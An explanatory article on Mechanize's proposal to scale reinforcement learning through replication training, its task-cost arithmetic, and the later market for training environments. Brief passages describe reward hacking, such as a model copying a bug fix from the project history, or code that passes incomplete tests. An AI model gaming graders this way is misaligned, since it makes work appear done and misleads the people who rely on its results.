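# Mechanize's "GPT-3 moment for RL" and replication training

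## Reinforcement learning and the founders' views before June 2025

Mechanize is a San Francisco startup that builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practice computer work. In June 2025 its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, predicted that reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training models, would soon have a breakthrough like the one OpenAI's language model GPT-3 brought in 2020. They proposed achieving this through replication training, in which a model must build software that behaves exactly like an existing program. The prediction grew out of views about data, work and the pace of AI that they had published over the preceding months.

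### Pretraining, GPT-3 and reinforcement learning

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the model predicts each next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the words that came next more likely. Nobody lists the skills the model should acquire, but predicting recipes, court rulings and source code equally well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and ability to continue unfamiliar patterns.

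GPT-3 made that last ability famous. Before 2020, a developer who wanted a model to translate or answer questions usually took a pretrained model and trained it further on many examples of that one task. With GPT-3, a user could often skip this step by typing a description of the task and a few worked examples, which the model followed without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 matched systems with task-specific training on some tests and fell well short on others. But a single model could attempt all of these tasks, and larger models made better use of the examples than smaller ones.

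RL comes after pretraining, and in it the model attempts tasks. Suppose a small program counts the days between two dates and gets leap years wrong. The model's task is to repair it. The environment is an isolated computer with the program's files, an editor and a command line. The model makes eight complete attempts, or rollouts, which differ because it chooses its steps partly at random. In one it rewrites the whole calendar routine, and in another it changes a single line. A program called the grader then runs a set of tests on each result and awards 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

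If three of the eight attempts succeed, the average score is 3/8, or 0.375. In a common form of RL, the training program compares each attempt with that average, so the successes are 0.625 above it and the failures are 0.375 below. It then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to those differences. The group size is the number of attempts compared, which is eight here.

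If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Incomplete tests can also reward incorrect code. For example, 1900 was not a leap year, but if no test checks that year, a repair that mishandles it scores as high as a correct one. Much of the work in RL is therefore writing tasks of the right difficulty and graders that are hard to fool. Besiroglu compared building the environments to making "a very boring video game", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

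### Three forecasters and their timelines

All three founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI and forecasts its effects. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). Besiroglu met Erdil, then a computer science undergraduate in Ankara, in a chat group for the forecasting site Metaculus, and later hired him. Barnett, who had studied computer science at Berkeley, thought his own forecasts were among the most aggressive at Epoch and Erdil's the most conservative.

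Erdil's published forecasts date back to November 2023, when they appeared in Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue among three forecasters. Erdil and Barnett then debated their differences in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast episode that Epoch released on 28 March 2025. In April, Erdil and Besiroglu spoke at length with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, and Erdil (2025) wrote out his reasoning in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. The milestones differ between forecasts.

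| Date | Founder | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years (median) | Habryka |
| March 2025 | Erdil | AI can do any job that a person could do remotely | about 30 years | Erdil and Barnett |
| March 2025 | Erdil | Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running | about 35 years (median) | Erdil and Barnett |
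| March 2025 | Barnett | Economic growth above 5% a year | 10 to 15 years | Erdil and Barnett |
| April 2025 | Erdil | AI can do literally everything that people do remotely | around 2045 | Patel |
| April 2025 | Besiroglu | The same | five years, or 20%, sooner than Erdil | Patel |
| 26 April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | about 20 years (median), with a 30% chance within 10 | Erdil |

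Erdil's figure for remote work thus fell by about ten years between late March and late April. A chapter heading in Patel's episode refers to three more decades, although 2045 was only two decades away. Barnett's median estimate was that economic growth would reach 30% a year, an unprecedented rate, in 20 years or slightly more. Even if AI became as good as people at everything, he was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would reach that rate.

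Erdil began his written case by estimating that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. He assumed that AI would have automated this work once its annual revenue reached that sum, and used the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue as the current figure. Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept multiplying at its recent rate, but would take centuries if it kept rising by the same amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023. Erdil chose a forecast between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He cited internet companies, whose revenue doubled yearly in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold. He added that any allowance for a slowdown would yield multi-decade timelines, but this is too strong, since a mild slowdown would extend eight years to perhaps ten or twelve.

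A separate estimate based on computing power gave a similar date. Erdil expected AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaced, and in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains.

The numbers rested on a judgment about which skills matter. Erdil relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines. Evolution has had far longer to tune movement, common sense and the pursuit of goals than to tune algebra. His favorite example was Anthropic's model Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. Claude had been trained on walkthroughs and could have explained how to leave the cave at Mount Moon, but it wandered there for days. Erdil thought progress in mathematics had been dramatic but saw no comparable trend in agency, the ability to carry out a plan and change it when something goes wrong.

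Besiroglu told Patel that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over about a decade, and that roughly every three had brought one major capability: first complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning. He thought perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude were affordable, which at that rate would yield roughly one more breakthrough before growth slowed. But he saw several capabilities still missing, including agency and coherence over long stretches of work.

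Barnett agreed that models had most of these failings but predicted a shorter timeline. He was struck by how quickly models passed each new test designed to expose their weaknesses, and he expected the simple reasoning mistakes that troubled Erdil to disappear within a few years. He thought the larger obstacle was that models lost track of a conversation after a few hours, whereas most jobs depend on months of accumulated context. He believed he and Erdil disagreed largely because they had different views of transfer learning, meaning how much training on one kind of material improves performance on another.

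### Why they founded Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. The company would produce virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data, with the aim of automating the whole economy. The founders were betting that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary labor, and much less from the "geniuses in a data center" that others in the industry expected. They noted that US workers earn about $18 trillion a year in total, and workers worldwide around $60 trillion.

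The March conversation between Erdil and Barnett largely explains why people who expected full automation to take decades started a company to bring it about. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that the missing ingredient for agency was data. He thought a trillion tokens (pieces of text) recording models as they made plans and carried them out might well be enough, but nobody had such data and he saw no clear way to produce it. Barnett suggested recording people at work until a model could succeed some of the time, then using RL to train the model on its own successful rollouts. Erdil called this probably the most promising route he could see. Three weeks later they had a company whose product was the missing data. Long timelines also help the business case, because a startup that sells what the field lacks has little to offer if existing trends will bring full automation in three years.

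The founders were far from certain that the plan would work. Erdil told Patel that the recipe behind reasoning models might well fail when applied to agency. Besiroglu said developers would have to rethink how they train models.

Barnett also had a moral reason for wanting faster AI progress that predates Mechanize. In April 2024, he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he began in 2020, that faster AI would probably benefit the people alive at the time, mainly through medicine. He would refuse to cure aging if it meant raising the probability of human extinction by 40 percentage points, but he expected it to be fairly easy to make AI systems behave as people intend. He considered GPT-4's behavior the best available evidence for this.

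The launch drew heavy criticism online. Many critics feared that advanced AI could end in catastrophe and called it irresponsible to speed up its arrival, especially once Mechanize chose software engineering as its first target. They particularly worried about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own software and progress accelerates uncontrollably without any new hardware. Barnett replied that he thought this unlikely. Even if it were likely, he would still expect the work to do more good than harm, because the gains to living people were clear and the long-run damage was speculative. He has made the same argument about AI companies in general, arguing that if AI comes late, many of his relatives, like other people's, will die before the medical advances arrive, so acceleration is acceptable as long as adequate safety measures go with it. He answered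 the objection that nobody gave AI companies the right to gamble with eight billion lives by saying that he judges actions by their consequences and sees little moral difference between causing a harm and allowing one.

All of this depends on the size of the risk. Erdil, who was also skeptical of the software-only singularity, still gave about a 10% chance that AI software progress would speed up tenfold for some months in the next decade while the stock of computing hardware no more than doubled. A critic can accept that estimate and consider it far too high to ignore. Barnett has not changed his position, and in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) he again based his case on benefits to people alive now.

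### The May 2025 essay on software engineering

On 30 May 2025, the founders set out a more specific plan for the company in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They observed that models already beat most human engineers on narrow coding tasks but still need close supervision. They granted the skeptics' point that models learn far less efficiently than brains, but did not conclude that researchers must design a cleverer method. In their reading of AI's history, hand-crafted methods lose to general ones that use huge amounts of computation, and the general ones need data. Someone with all of today's hardware but only the digital text of 1980 could not have trained GPT-4. They argued that software engineering was in the same position in 2025.

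They applied this to the best-known weakness of RL: models become good at the tasks they practice but generalize poorly to others. Erdil and colleagues called this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". A model that practices on a few kinds of task can score well with tricks that suit only those tasks. As environments become richer and more varied, such tricks stop working, and training should begin to favor general skill. They supported this by analogy with pretraining, where training on a wide range of text had produced a wide range of abilities, but the essay includes no experiment in which a wider range of RL tasks did the same. The claim also fits poorly with Besiroglu's remark to Patel, some weeks earlier, about rethinking how models learn.

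The founders planned to train models on human data first and then with RL. A model trained on recordings of professionals will succeed at some tasks from the start, which gives RL successes to reinforce. Without that training, it may fail every attempt and learn nothing. Once the model has some successes to learn from, more computation should improve its performance fairly directly. The founders expected that models would eventually learn on the job from their own successes and failures, as people do, and would no longer need purpose-built environments.

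Environments in 2025 were a long way from supporting this. Erdil and colleagues asked readers to imagine learning software engineering with no internet access, no search in the messaging program Slack, and no more than two colleagues at a time. Grading was the harder obstacle. A program can easily check whether a code change passes a thorough set of existing tests. It is much harder to grade automatically whether code will be easy to maintain, whether an early design decision will constrain the project later, or whether the model understood a customer who could not say exactly what she wanted. Without a way to grade these things, developers cannot tell whether they have built an independent engineer or a tool that saves engineers time.

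For the same reason, the founders did not expect programmers to vanish soon. Compilers already wrote nearly all machine code, and a web developer in 2025 could add in one line a feature that took pages of custom code in 2000, yet employment in the field had grown. The founders expected that as AI took over the typing, engineers would spend more time deciding what to build, planning, testing and coordinating with other teams. In their view, a company could do without software expertise only when AI could handle nearly everything a person does at a computer, and by then AI would probably have taken over much other office work. Software engineering might therefore be one of the last white-collar jobs that AI automates completely, even if it is one of the first that AI automates in part.

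## The June 2025 essay and its arithmetic

Three weeks after their essay on software engineering, the founders made a prediction about the whole field. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predicted that developers would stop fitting models to a handful of environments and start training them on thousands. The argument has five steps:

1. GPT-3 often made separate training for each task unnecessary.
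2. RL in 2025 is where language models were before GPT-3. Developers train models on a few narrow kinds of task, and performance drops quickly on anything else.
3. With enough environments of enough different kinds, RL will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.
4. Developers can afford this, because computing power dominates the cost of training.
5. Existing software can supply the tasks, because a program can check whether a copy behaves like the original.

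They concluded that RL would soon have its own GPT-3 moment and that replication training would largely bring it about.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that variety in training produces general ability, and the only support for this, as in the May essay, is the comparison with pretraining. Barnett and colleagues also wrote that RL could grow to the size of pretraining without adding much to overall costs. That may be true of the tasks, if they are cheap relative to computing power, but a developer that uses as much computation for RL as for pretraining roughly doubles its computing bill.

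### From six years to ten thousand

The founders measured RL data by model-facing task-time, the time people would need to do every task in the training set once. They started with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and assumed it was trained with RL on about 600,000 math problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need 50,000 hours to do them all, or about six years of continuous work.

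Barnett and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used 6e23 FLOP (6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations). To match the pretraining compute of a leading model, RL would need about 6e26 FLOP, a thousand times as much. If developers kept the same group size and number of epochs (passes through the full task set), they would need a thousand times as many tasks, or 6,000 years of task-time. Barnett and colleagues had little evidence on how group sizes and epochs would change, so they gave 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

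Mechanize compared this with GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text, which the company thought would take people tens of thousands of years to write. At 30 words a minute, that text would take about 14,000 years of nonstop typing, so by this measure RL would need roughly as much human activity as GPT-3 did.

The 6,000 years follow from a simple product:

computation = tasks × epochs × group size × tokens per rollout × operations per token

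With the computation fixed at 6e26, anything that makes each task consume more of it lowers the number of tasks required. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the essay's assumptions | Task-time required |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 years |
| Group size of 16 instead of 64 | 24,000 years |
| Twice as many epochs | 3,000 years |
| Rollouts of 100,000 tokens instead of 4,000, on tasks that still take a person five minutes | 240 years |
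| Rollouts of 100,000 tokens, on tasks that take a person about two hours | 6,000 years |
| A model that uses ten times as many parameters for each token | 600 years |

Barnett and colleagues flagged only group size and epochs as uncertain, but rollout length and model size matter just as much. Two months later, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that rollouts on frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they expected the average to reach half a million within a year.

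Both figures for DeepSeek-R1 were wrong. The 6e23 figure came from an estimate Erdil made earlier in 2025, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. He multiplied 8,000 training steps by 1,024 problems per step, 64 rollouts per problem and 4,000 tokens per rollout to get about 2 trillion tokens, then multiplied that by about 300 billion operations per token. DeepSeek had not published the number of problems or rollouts, so Erdil took both from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them his biggest source of uncertainty.

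The company disclosed them in a later version of its paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version Erdil's estimate covered, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. That makes 5.3 million rollouts, about 1% of the 524 million in his estimate. At 4,000 to 10,000 tokens each, they would have taken roughly 1e22 FLOP. The total could be higher, judging by how long the chips ran. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts their running time at 3.75% of the pretraining total, which is about 1e23 FLOP if the chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining. Erdil's estimate had implied about 20% of pretraining compute, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*.

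The 600,000 "problems" were worked solutions that the model produced after its first round of RL, not RL tasks. DeepSeek used them in a later stage where the model learned by imitation. Erdil's own newsletter had described them correctly. The supplement to the published paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists about 80,000 RL problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. At five minutes each, these come to nine months instead of six years. The five-minute figure is also a guess, since the problems range from multiple-choice questions to international olympiad mathematics.

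These errors have opposite effects on the estimate. A smaller set of tasks lowers it, but a smaller amount of computation raises it, because RL then has further to grow before it reaches 6e26 FLOP. With nine months of task-time and between 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP, the same extrapolation gives roughly 5,000 to 45,000 years. The founders' 10,000 falls inside that range, though partly by luck. DeepSeek's reported steps and epochs imply about 208,000 distinct problems, not 80,000, which would multiply both ends of the range by 2.6 and put 10,000 below it.

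### Continuous years and working years

To convey the size of the target, Barnett and colleagues compared it with Windows Server 2008, the video game Grand Theft Auto V and the operating system Red Hat Linux 7.1, each of which they estimated took around 10,000 years of human effort. But the six-year figure for DeepSeek-R1 counts 24 hours a day, while the project figures appear to be in working years.

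Microsoft's *Windows Server 2008 RTM* (2008) mentions three years of work and over 5,000 contributors, or about 15,000 person-years if all of them stayed throughout. Grand Theft Auto V took five years, according to Fortune's *Grand Theft Auto V targets $1.5 billion video game bounty* (2013). MCV's *Over 1000 people made GTA V* puts the number of developers above 1,000, so the same assumption gives at least 5,000 person-years. Wheeler (2001), in *More Than a Gigabuck*, applied a standard cost model to the 30 million lines of code in Red Hat Linux 7.1 and estimated about 8,000 person-years.

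Ten thousand years of continuous effort is almost 44,000 years of work at 2,000 hours a year, so the target is some three to nine times the size of these projects. It amounts to about a billion five-minute tasks, or 550,000 tasks of 160 hours, roughly a month's work each. Barnett and colleagues thought writing RL tasks by hand on this scale would be as impractical as writing a pretraining corpus by hand. Developers pretrain models on text that people have already written for other reasons, and the founders wanted to use existing software in the same way.

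### A replication task, step by step

They suggested starting with command-line tools for obscure hashing and encryption algorithms. A hashing tool reads a file and prints a short code that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. An obscure algorithm is a good choice because the model is unlikely to have memorized the code. A task might work like this:

1. The designer chooses an existing tool as the reference implementation and writes a specification. It explains how the tool cuts a file into 64-byte blocks, how it fills up an incomplete block, what arithmetic it performs, and what it prints when the user mistypes an option.
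2. The model receives the specification, an editor and a compiler, and writes its own version. The designer keeps the original out of reach so that the model cannot copy it.
3. The grader runs both programs on several hundred inputs. These include an empty file, files just under and just over 64 bytes, a very large file and some invalid options.
4. The grader compares the outputs byte by byte and awards 1 if they all match and 0 if any differ.

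The method is attractive mainly because the designer needs no answer key, since the original program produces the correct output for any input. Barnett and colleagues described the grading as objective because a copy either behaves identically or does not. But the grader tests only a sample of the copy's behavior, so a copy that fails on files above four gigabytes gets full marks if no test file is that large.

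All-or-nothing rewards cause trouble on hard tasks because every rollout in a group may fail. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of G rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^G. In a group of 64, that chance is 47% when p is 1%, but only 6% when p is 0.1%. In groups of 16, which DeepSeek used, the chances are 15% and 1.6%.

The model learns nothing from a group without a success, because every reward equals the average. When rewards differ, DeepSeek's formula divides each reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary), which gives a rare success a large weight. If one rollout in 64 succeeds, it gets a weight of about +7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards, only groups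 with both successes and failures produce a learning signal. At a 0.1% success rate, 94% of 64-rollout groups would have no successes, so the computation spent on them would be wasted.

The comparison with the group's average causes part of the problem. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) examines a simpler rule that gives every success +1 and every failure −1. Under this rule, a group that fails entirely still changes the model, and on average the change raises the chance of at least one success in a group. But such a group contains no correct program to reinforce, so the change can only make the failed programs less likely.

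Partial credit is a more direct remedy. If one version passes 30 of 100 tests and another passes 50, their scores differ even though both are wrong. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports experiments on coding problems that a model had never solved in many attempts. Training with all-or-nothing rewards failed. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first and then stalled. The researchers succeeded when they started by rewarding the share of tests passed and later switched to all-or-nothing rewards. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which covers low-level code for AMD's graphics chips, estimates that giving credit for code that merely compiles raised the usable learning signal from near zero to about 44%.

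Partial credit helps less for a hashing tool. One wrong constant corrupts every hash, so a nearly finished program may score no better than a very poor one, while a program that only rejects invalid options gets a few points. A spreadsheet or text editor has many independent features, so its scores would increase more gradually as the program improved.

### What the founders expected it to teach

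Barnett and colleagues chose replication because it exercises skills that models in 2025 often lacked. To copy a 10,000-line encryption tool, a model has to read long instructions closely, carry them out precisely, notice and recover from its earlier mistakes, and maintain its standards through work that might take people a month. Because a program that only looks finished earns nothing, the model should also learn to push past obstacles. A developer who replaces this all-or-nothing reward with partial credit to get training started weakens that last lesson.

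The founders conceded that thorough tests take a lot of engineering effort to write and that the tasks are somewhat artificial. Engineers rarely have to reproduce a program exactly, although they sometimes do when they move software to a new system or rewrite an old one. Barnett and colleagues also did not expect replication training to automate all work. They thought a model could become a sophisticated coder and still be poor at high-level management, or at planning outside narrow areas of software. They saw the method as a step toward a later one, just as pretraining had to come before replication training.

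### Does the GPT-3 analogy hold?

The founders proposed to make RL a much larger training step on top of pretraining, whereas GPT-3 made a training step unnecessary. This difference is mostly an objection to the name "GPT-3 moment". Erdil and colleagues had already written in May that neither human data nor RL alone could have produced models as capable as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1. If the analogy holds, developers will no longer need separate RL for each new kind of task, and that could happen without any change to pretraining.

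A more substantial difference is how text and software supply their answers. In a document, each next word is the correct answer to a prediction, so nobody has to write a grader. A replication task needs a specification, a working copy of the original and a set of tests. The founders' best answer is that the original does most of the grading, and a program can generate thousands of test inputs. Commenters in the Hacker News thread *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) pointed out that someone has to work backwards from the code to a complete description, which may be harder than writing the program. The essay doesn't address this work. Others replied that models could draft the descriptions and that many programs already follow published standards. Both replies are reasonable, but they reduce the work of making tasks without bringing it close to zero, as it was for text.

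Equal amounts of human time can also provide very different amounts of feedback. GPT-3 received feedback on 300 billion predictions during training. Suppose a developer trained a model on 550,000 month-long tasks, with 64 rollouts per task in each of 14 epochs, the number Erdil's estimate implies if there were 600,000 problems. That would yield about 490 million pass-or-fail results, some 600 times fewer. The founders could answer that RL needs much less feedback because it starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results support this. Its score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with only 5.3 million rollouts. However, DeepSeek had trained it on competition mathematics, so the gain is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of work.

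The hardest objection to answer is that replication training lacks variety. The thesis calls for thousands of diverse environments, but replication training is a single family of tasks in which the model writes code to a complete specification and a program checks the result. The best reply is that software is used in almost every field. To rebuild a tax calculator, a chess engine and a music editor, a model would have to learn something about tax, chess and sound. It would also have to read carefully and recover from mistakes, which are useful skills in any job.

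But the tasks vary much more in subject than in form. Someone has always written down the goal in advance, so the model never has to find out what a customer wants or decide which of two projects is worth doing. In May, the founders had named vague customer requests as something that is hard to grade. In August, Erdil and colleagues argued that tasks generated in bulk tend to be less diverse, which is a problem for a plan that needs half a million month-long tasks.

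The disagreement is over whether a model that learns habits such as persistence and self-correction in code will also apply them to other work. If it does, the narrow form of the tasks matters little. Otherwise, replication training could produce superb programmers with nothing like GPT-3's adaptability. The founders' doubts about management and planning outside software suggest that they took this possibility seriously.

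## The market for training tasks and the dispute over pace, August 2025 to late 2026

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published on 18 August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI labs would come to prefer quality over quantity in training tasks, and that within about a year they would spend a few thousand dollars on each task used to train their flagship models. Two months earlier, the founders had proposed turning existing software into tasks on a huge scale.

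### Why labs might pay thousands of dollars for a task

The forecast starts from the cost of training on a task. At the time, the AI company xAI charged $15 per million tokens of output from its model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treated this price as the cost of computing power, because a lab can't serve customers with chips it is using for training. They assumed a group size of 64 and that five training runs would use the same task.

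| | August 2025 | Forecast for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per rollout | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost of one rollout | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Cost of one training run (64 rollouts) | $96 | $480 |
| Cost of five training runs | $480 | $2,400 |

The fivefold increase extends a trend in rollout length that Epoch AI had observed. The founders based the group size on a mistaken belief about DeepSeek-R1. With the groups of 16 rollouts that DeepSeek used, the five-run totals would be $120 and $600.

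Erdil and colleagues then argued that tasks and computing power are complements: each is worth more when the other is good. A lab that buys a task for $100 and spends $2,400 training on it risks wasting most of the $2,400, which they compared to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They concluded that labs would raise spending on both in proportion.

However, complementarity doesn't determine how much a lab should spend on tasks and how much on computation. Suppose performance is proportional to D^a × C^b, where D is spending on tasks and C is spending on computation. For a fixed total budget, the best split is D/C = a/b. If performance responds equally strongly to both, a lab should match its $2,400 of computation with a $2,400 task. If it responds ten times as strongly to computation, the lab should pay $240 for the task. Erdil and colleagues didn't estimate a or b, so their figure of a few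 thousand dollars depends on an unstated assumption that a and b are similar.

The forecast is also in tension with the June plan. Erdil and colleagues expected labs to replace tasks generated in bulk by programs or written by low-paid contractors with tasks from full-time experts who spend months learning a subject. Replication could still make each good task cheaper, since the expert needs no answer key, but that is a smaller benefit than the mass production the founders had hoped for. Cost alone would not rule out the larger plan, since 550,000 month-long tasks at $2,400 each would come to about $1.3 billion.

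### Greenblatt's doubts about the price

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, reached a similar view of spending independently. He published *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* in September 2025 and learned of the Mechanize essay only when a commenter linked to it. He agreed with the essay's direction but thought it overstated average spending per environment a year later by "maybe 10x or more", which would put the average at a few hundred dollars or less.

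Greenblatt estimated that computing costs $10 to $1,000 per task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. The founders' five runs of 64 rollouts total 320, well within his range, so the two sides disagree about the cost of each rollout. Greenblatt expected labs to train on many smaller tasks that need fewer tokens. He also pointed out that labs can easily charge customers three times what the computation costs them. He conceded that much of the gap would close for the hardest software tasks.

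He also expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computation for RL. Labs have an established way to buy more chips, but they can't quickly hire and organize the people who write good tasks. He found it plausible that labs would pay thousands of dollars for some excellent environments, but much less plausible that a typical one would cost that much.

Greenblatt still thought the total could be large. He put OpenAI's spending in 2025 at around $30 billion and Anthropic's at perhaps $6 billion, and considered it reasonable for a lab to devote a twentieth of its budget to environments. For a company of OpenAI's size, that comes to more than $1 billion. By his estimate, $1 billion would buy any one of these:

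- 10 million environments at $100, about an hour of a decent engineer's time each
- 1 million environments at $1,000
- 100,000 environments at $10,000

Engineers often produce environments in batches, with many variations on one design, so a lab could put a lot of labor into each design. Greenblatt also expected developers to get better at making environments, and thought this might improve quality more than extra spending would.

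### Would better environments speed up progress?

Most of Greenblatt's post concerns pace. He had often heard that labs had so far trained on poor environments, and that performance would jump once they obtained good ones. He replied that labs had been improving their environments all along, and that these improvements had probably driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. He argued that a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that progress would slow if the advances stopped. He thought perhaps two advances in about 20 years had broken the trend massively: deep learning at scale, beginning with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and generative pretraining, beginning with GPT-1.

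This does not contradict the founders' main thesis. Varied environments could produce general ability, as they predicted, and progress could still follow its earlier trend if that trend already depended on discoveries of this size. Faster progress would not mean that full automation was near, since the founders thought it might be decades away.

Greenblatt considered several objections, including that labs might have only just begun to take environments seriously. He answered that they would then take people and money from other projects that were almost as useful, so the net gain would be small. He granted that progress would speed up if environments were a far better investment than anything else available, but saw little public evidence for this.

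Models might also learn to build good environments for themselves. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, because a model that can't build a good environment alone can still help an engineer build a mediocre one. He guessed that engineers need a few days to create a new class of high-quality environments. To do the same without help, a model would probably have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he thought was roughly three years away based on the trend.

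Another possibility was that labs had been bungling their largest training runs and would soon get them right. Greenblatt thought they would always bungle them to some extent, because each new run is larger than any before it. He also thought fixing the mistakes would bring a limited gain. A lab that can't make its largest run work can train at a quarter of the size until it solves the problem, so mistakes should rarely reduce effective computing power by more than a factor of four, which he equated with about half a year of progress.

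OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was rumored to rely on a new way of checking answers. Greenblatt guessed that the method would add less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same method.

One commenter replied that Greenblatt relied heavily on a trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete, and that this trend was noisy and covered only about two years. Another doubted that improvements were already "priced in", because labs lack the people to test all their ideas. That criticism has some force, since traders can act on a good idea within minutes, while a lab may leave one unused for a year. But if such delays have always been normal, the past trend already includes them, and Greenblatt's argument still holds.

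His forecast of the pace has held up less well. In September 2025, he extended the trend and predicted that in three years models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take professionals a month. In 2026, he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he expected models to reach the same success rate by the end of that year on software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the tasks need few new ideas and the results are easy to check. He also raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

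This progress is well above the trend he had used, but better environments may not be the cause, because labs also improved pretraining and bought more computing power over the same period. The largest gains did come where a program can check the answer, as one would expect if RL was responsible. The founders also make a harder prediction, that such training will improve work unlike the training tasks.

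### What labs bought and what they paid

In early 2026, Barber and Denain collected prices for Epoch AI's newsletter from 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and smaller AI developers.

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Exceptionally complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful replica of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
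| Contract with a supplier | from $300,000–$500,000 to over $1 million a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

A replica can serve hundreds of tasks. If a lab used the $300,000 replica for 300 tasks, that would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

Neither forecast looks very good or very bad against these prices. The founders' prediction of a few thousand dollars is just above the usual range, and Greenblatt's figure of a few hundred or less is at or below the bottom of it. The founders had given labs until about August 2026, so the interviews took place roughly half a year too early to settle which forecast was right. The interviews also cover mainly what outside suppliers charged, while one founder of an environment company reported that labs were doing substantially more of the work themselves.

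Total spending fits Greenblatt's view better. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That report doesn't establish that Anthropic spent the money, but even $1 billion would be only about 5% of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development in 2026. The comparison is rough, because it mixes two companies and the $19 billion covers much more than RL, but it gives no sign that labs spend similar sums on tasks and computation.

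The founders were right that quality would become a major concern. Buyers worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug might search the project's history and copy the fix its developers later made. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed in at least 2 to 3% of attempts, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts, so that training would have something to reinforce. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and dropping a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time.

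Labs still used contractors. Mercor and Surge, known for selling human-labeled data, now also sold environments, and they appealed mainly because they could staff a large project quickly. Suppliers found managing these workers harder than recruiting them. One researcher complained that many website replicas were too buggy to be useful.

Demand was also spreading from mathematics and code to office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. The founders had called for this kind of variety. But a lab that buys a copy of Salesforce to teach a model to use Salesforce is still training for a particular job, as developers did before GPT-3. If varied training works as the founders hoped, labs should not need many of these purchases.

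### What Mechanize built

Mechanize, with a staff of about 35, sold its tasks to leading AI labs, which used them to train models or measure their abilities. It kept the details of this work confidential, but its guide for job applicants describes how its engineers made the tasks. One engineer took each task from idea to finished grader in roughly a week, spending most of that time testing the grader. Coding agents wrote most of the code.

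Few of the guide's examples resemble replication. In one, a model must question a simulated colleague to track down a subtle display error. In another, it tests a new feature and reports any problems. Mechanize especially valued tasks that exposed poor judgment, such as making an important design decision without consulting the people it affects. The graders combined ordinary tests with a second language model that judged the work against written criteria. This method differs greatly from the byte-by-byte comparison that the founders had praised for its objectivity, but it lets the company grade some skills that replication leaves out.

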